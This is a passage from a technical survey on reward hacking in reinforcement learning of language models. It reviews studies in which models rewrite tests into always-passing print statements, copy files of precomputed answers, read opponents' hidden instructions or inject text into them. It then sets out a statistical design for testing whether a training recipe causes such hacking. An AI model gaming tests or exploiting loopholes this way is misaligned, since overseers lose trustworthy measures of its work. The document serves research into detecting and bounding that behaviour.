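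These curves give a typical gold score at each distance, so they are not recipe-level estimates in the sense above, which would give the share of repeated runs that lose more than some amount. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model instead of training policies, so their results leave out the chance discoveries that make one reinforcement-learning run differ from another.

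### One environment, different starting models

Experiments with loopholes also show that the same environment can produce very different behaviour from different models, so an environment has no hacking rate of its own. Much of the evidence for this is only suggestive. For example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on coding environments that Anthropic used in production. A model that learned to hack in those environments also showed signs of broader misalignment, including sabotage-like behaviour, in some other evaluations. This finding concerns the consequences of hacking in realistic training and does not compare starting models.

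Thaman's benchmark compares 13 finished models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and repairing damaged data. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The two models share an architecture and pretraining. V3 was then trained mainly to imitate examples, while R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining.

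Chance is unlikely to explain such a gap, but the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in their entire post-training. Thaman calls the comparison observational for that reason. The rates for separate task families deserve less weight. One exploit among a family's 60 scored steps would give a rate of 1.7%, but V3's rates range from 0.4% to 0.8%, so they must reflect some weighting or further runs.

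An exploit on this benchmark does not necessarily lower the true reward either. In one case, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, which counted as both an exploit and a correct result. R1-Zero exploited more shortcuts than V3 and also completed slightly more tasks correctly (81.2% versus 77.8%). Thaman trained none of the models, so the benchmark includes no sequence of checkpoints with a rising proxy return.

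Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B in the same coding environment. Both models could overwrite the tests, though the prompt never suggested it. On medium and hard problems, both went through the same three phases in each of five runs. For about ten steps they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests contained checks that their own programs failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always pass, and hacking became dominant. If the runs had stopped at step 20, hacking would have appeared to be dying out.

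Phi-4-mini kept solving the easier problems and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did return to hacking. Both models were trained with the same environment and algorithm, but they differ in many ways besides their ability to solve the problems.

Wu and Tang therefore also varied the supply of honest rewards within each model by lowering the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to an update from 50 to 10 per step. Both models returned to hacking sooner as this limit fell. Because only the limit changed, this is good evidence that models hack sooner when honest rewards are scarce. The result also fits the simulator's relative scores, in which a hack counts for more when few other outputs succeed.

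*Countdown-Code* adds evidence about what a model has learned before reinforcement learning. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution and the test. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the solution solves the original problem. A hack passes the test without solving the original problem, so its true reward is always zero.

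When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The researchers then tried training the models to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions happened to be hacks. With this added step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B also learned to hack. Their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning, and their true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked.

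These differences between models are only weak evidence about the cause, because model size and training method changed together. The researchers trained all the weights of the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, but trained only a set of added weights in the larger ones. The paper also does not mention repeated runs with different random seeds. Onset times varied so much in *SimHack* that a small difference in timing between two single runs is little evidence that the models differ.

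In the first of the paper's two better-controlled experiments, the researchers gave three small models 2,000 examples each and varied only the share of hacks among them. All three models began hacking later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% whatever the share. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final rate, which levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger shares.

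The second experiment removed the hacks from the o4-mini solutions and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout training, and the true reward rose to about 0.78. With the hacks included, the final model had hacked on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token. The only difference between the two cases was in fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning.

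## How to test a local claim so that it can fail

Because small changes to the training data can decide whether a model learns to hack, a claim about a training recipe has to describe the recipe exactly. It also needs a possible result that would count against it. For a coding model, such a claim could read:

*In at most 5% of runs of this recipe, with a budget of 600 steps, the realised drop is larger than five percentage points.*

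Only the random seed changes between runs. The realised drop is calculated from 13 checkpoints: the starting model and the policy at every 50th step. Each checkpoint answers 1,000 held-out tasks five times each, and its true return is the share of those answers that pass hidden tests.

### Fixing the terms before training

The developer has to make each of these choices before seeing any results, because each can change the result. Saving fewer checkpoints, for example, can hide part of a drop, and a developer who picks the margin afterwards can set it just above the largest drop that occurred. If all runs share one shuffle of the prompts, as in each recipe of Deng and colleagues, the claim covers only that shuffle. Drawing a new shuffle for every run extends the claim to shuffles in general without requiring more runs.

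The margin also needs a scale. Karwowski and colleagues divided each drop by the distance between the worst and best possible returns. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues against using the worst case as a reference, because it describes an agent that sets out to do harm, while the usual worry is harm as a by-product. The paper proposes comparing performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Suppose the best possible return is 1, the return without an agent is 0 and the worst possible return is −1,000. A fall from 1 to −10 covers only 1.1% of the full range, but the result is far worse than having no agent. Stating the margin in the units of the true reward is therefore safer, with a separate record of whether the final policy is worse than the starting model or than no model at all. For example, a run whose pass rate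 goes from 60% to 75% and then to 68% drops seven points from its peak but ends eight points above its start.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose three of ten runs end with a pass rate of 20% and seven with 60%, and the developer scores 1,000 answers from each. The average pass rate is 48%. Its standard error is half a percentage point if the developer treats the 10,000 answers as independent, but six points if the developer calculates it from the variation between runs. Scoring more answers would make each run's result more precise, but the standard error would stay near six points because there would still be only ten runs.

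If a recipe's drop rate is p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n, just as n rollouts all miss a rare output. The highest rate that n clean runs still allow at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all clean | Highest drop rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Deng and colleagues used ten runs per recipe for their main test, so it can support only a weak claim about any one recipe. Each run of their larger model took about 49 GPU hours, so 59 runs would take roughly 2,900.

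Seven or more drops in 59 runs would refute the claim, because a drop rate of 5% produces that many less than 3% of the time. Between one and six drops would leave it undecided. Adding runs until the claim passes would invalidate the confidence level, so any allowance for drops must be planned in advance. A plan with 93 runs can allow one drop. It also gives a good recipe a better chance of passing. If the actual drop rate is 1%, the chance of no drops in 59 runs is only 55%, while the chance of at most one drop in 93 runs is 76%.

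The runs must be independent starting at the first step. Runs that branch from a shared checkpoint at step 100 share any hack the model had learned by then, so they are evidence only about what happens after that checkpoint.

### Measuring the drop within a run

The realised drop is measured from the best earlier checkpoint score, which is often high by luck. Suppose the true pass rate stays at 60% and the developer scores 163 answers per checkpoint. The best of the 12 earlier scores will be about six points above the final score on average, so a run in which nothing changed would appear to exceed the margin. With 5,000 answers per checkpoint, the average gap is about one point.

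Showing that a drop occurred and ruling one out require different tests. To show that one occurred, the developer can use the first set of scores to choose the suspicious pair of checkpoints, then score new answers from both. Chance variation in the first scores may have influenced the choice, but it doesn't affect the new scores. If the later checkpoint's new score is lower by more than about 6.6 points, this confirms a drop of more than five points.

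To rule out a drop in a run, the developer has to show that no pair of checkpoints has one. With 5,000 answers per checkpoint, the difference between two pass rates has a standard error of at most one point. The developer can count a run as clean if its largest measured drop is below 3.3 points. A run with a real drop of more than five points passes this test less than 5% of the time, while a run in which nothing changed passes at least 96% of the time. If a run fails, the developer needs to collect new answers for it. Any runs that remain undecided should count as drops when the aim is to establish the claim and as clean when the aim is to refute it.

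This design needs about 3.8 million scored answers for 59 runs, which is feasible with automatic tests but not with human judges. For open-ended text, a developer would have to save fewer checkpoints, accept a wider margin or rely on a judge model whose errors may change during training.

### Runs that end early

A run that stops at step 400 without a drop might have had one by step 600. If a hardware fault stopped it, the developer can resume it from the last saved state or replace it with a new run. Runs that someone stopped because their outputs looked odd are a bigger problem, since excluding them removes the runs most likely to fail.

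Suppose 5 of 59 runs stop early and the other 54 are clean. Excluding the five gives an upper limit of 5.4% on the drop rate, but counting them all as drops raises the limit to 17%. Statistical methods for medical trials in which patients leave early can use the steps a stopped run completed. These methods usually assume that the reason for stopping was unrelated to an approaching drop, which is doubtful if a person was watching the outputs.

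### Searching for failures

Ordinary runs are a poor way to measure the worst case, so a second arm of the test should look for failures deliberately. It could optimise the proxy harder, with a higher learning rate, a weaker KL penalty or more steps. It could also train the model on the proxy reward minus the true reward. In the coding example, programs that pass the weak check but fail the hidden tests would then score highest.

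If the search finds a policy with a higher proxy return than an earlier checkpoint and a true return 40 points lower, the largest drop in the reachable set is at least 40 points, provided that the set is defined to include policies found by that search method. A policy that took 2,000 steps to train is not evidence about a 600-step limit, and ordinary proxy training might never reach a policy trained on the difference between the proxy and true rewards.

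Finding such a policy doesn't refute the 5% claim, because ordinary runs may hardly ever produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* makes the similar point that optimising for a behaviour during evaluation can turn up cases too rare to matter in practice. Finding no such policy does little to support the claim either, because the search may have covered the wrong kind of input or got stuck at a local optimum.

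Some of the worst results will be errors in the true-reward measure, so someone has to check them by other means before reporting them as losses. Once a hack is confirmed, the developer can write a detector for it and count how often it occurs in the ordinary runs.

### Planted loopholes and the power of the test

Finding no hacking is informative only if the test would have detected it, and a developer can check this by planting a loophole whose use is easy to recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. Its testbed, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives the model a simulated file system alongside the game. In single-player games, the files may contain the solution, or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the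 model insert text into what the opponent reads. Because the researchers know where each loophole is, a program can flag its use without a human or a judge model.

The test covered 12 finished models, mostly with five attempts per game and loophole type. Each attempt was three games in a row. The hack rate is the share of attempts with at least one flagged action.

| Loophole | Average hack rate | Range across models |
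|---|---|---|
| Solution file | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| Bug in the source code | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Altering what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

How often a model exploited one loophole was a poor guide to how often it exploited another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of attempts. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of attempts and opened solution files in 10%. Testing a model on a single planted loophole is therefore not enough to show that it doesn't hack.

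How easy the loophole is to find also affects how often models hack. In Wordle, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 always opened the solution file when the prompt gave its location and never did when they had to look for it. The other three models in that experiment also hacked less as the file became harder to find. In another experiment with ten consecutive games, models often played several before their first hack and then nearly always hacked again, so a test with one game would have missed much of the hacking.

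For a training recipe, the developer can plant a loophole in a copy of the environment, train there, and check whether the true-return measure detects the runs in which the planted hack caused a drop. If it detects 16 of 20, or 80%, the developer has to divide the limit on the drop rate by 0.8, and getting below 5% takes 74 clean runs instead of 59. With 20 such runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 60%, which would require 99 clean runs. The runs with the planted loophole don't count towards these totals, because the loophole changes the recipe. The developer can also use the same environments to measure how often the search arm finds a loophole that is known to exist.

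This calibration carries over only if natural hacks are about as easy to detect as planted ones. Roth and colleagues found large differences even between bugs of the same type. They also acknowledge that a model may open a file while exploring, and a flagged action need not lower the true return. They tested only finished models and left the use of such environments during training to future work.

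### Forecasting outputs that are too rare to sample

Some hacks may be too rare to appear in either arm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates the probability p of the unwanted output for each test prompt, either from the model's token probabilities or by repeated sampling. It then converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

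Suppose one prompt in 100 produces a hack with probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 with p of at least 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 3.9 at one prompt in 100,000, a hack probability of about 2%.

The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous substances to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points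 out that a low estimate can hide a real failure, while a high one wastes auditing effort.

Such forecasts need a regular tail and test prompts that resemble future ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that even a random sample of future prompts can miss a dangerous kind that is rare but still common enough to appear later. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. They propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast. This training changes the model, so it needs a new evaluation.

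Other methods estimate how often a model fails on a particular prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the answers to estimate the original rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also found that rewording a question could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the rate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. An estimate for one set of prompts may therefore be useless if the prompts are reworded.

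Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a checkpoint from before safety training and one from after it. They reverse and exaggerate the change in token probabilities until failures become common, then extrapolate back. In one example, 2,000 direct rollouts per model typically contained no failures, while 1,024 rollouts of an exaggerated version contained 124. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

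In principle, the same construction could also extrapolate to later policies, by exaggerating the change from the starting model to the current checkpoint. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 3 and 1, repeating the change between checkpoints 1 and 3 gives probabilities in the ratio 1 : 9 : 81, and the true return falls from 1.38 to 1.19. Exponential reweighting would reach exactly this policy. A language model's later updates may take another direction, so for a real run this method would only suggest hacks to check.

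### Whether local claims are too narrow

A claim about a single recipe may give little assurance, because developers change their recipes constantly. A very large model may also be trained only once, so nobody will have 59 runs of it. The evidence then has to come from smaller models, and *SimHack* supports that approach only for the onset of hacking within one family of small models.

Sampling recipes as well as seeds answers part of the objection. If each of 59 runs uses a recipe drawn at random from a stated range of learning rates, data orders and penalties, and all the runs are clean, that limits the average drop rate over the range to 5%. This takes no more runs than testing one recipe, but the limit applies to the average, not to each recipe. If one recipe in 25 always failed, all 59 runs would still be clean about 9% of the time.

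If a single failure would be catastrophic, even a rate below 5% is poor assurance, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. A developer in that position needs safeguards that work when training goes wrong, such as evaluating the final policy directly before deployment. A worst-case claim would not help, since almost every proxy fails it.

### The definitions compared

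The table states each definition as a claim of safety, so that a loss or an inversion counts against it.

| Claim | What it ranges over | Data needed | What refutes it | What voids the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards are unhackable | All policies | The two rewards; no training run | One inversion | A change to either reward or the environment |
| The projected angle is at most θ | All actions in all states | A comparison of the rewards that includes rare outputs | Labels that imply a larger angle | A change to either reward or the possible outputs |
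| No inversion larger than ε | A fixed list of checkpoints | Both returns for every checkpoint | One confirmed inversion above ε | New checkpoints or different test prompts |
| An update did not cause hacking | The policies just before and after it | Very precise estimates of both returns | A higher proxy return with a lower true return | Any other update |
| A small proxy step does not lower the true return | One policy and one update rule | Rollouts with both scores | A clearly negative inner product | Further training, larger steps or another update rule |
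| Maximising a correlated proxy does not make the policy worse than the reference | Policies that maximise the proxy | Labelled rollouts from such a policy and the reference | A true return clearly below the reference's | A new reference policy, proxy or set of prompts |
| The loss stays within the correlation bound | Policies within a divergence limit | The correlation on reference rollouts and the divergence | A larger measured loss, which means an input was wrong | A new reference policy, different prompts or a looser limit |
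| At most 5% of runs drop by more than ε | Runs of one recipe | At least 59 independent runs with labelled checkpoints | Seven or more drops in 59 runs | A new model, more steps, or data and settings outside the recipe |
| Median hacking onset comes after a stated step | Runs of one recipe | Hack labels for every step of several runs | A median onset clearly before that step | A new recipe, or a hack that the labels miss |
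| No reachable policy loses more than L | Everything the method and budget could produce | A proof or a known limit on the true reward; runs are not enough | One reachable policy with a larger loss | A new starting model, stronger method or larger budget |
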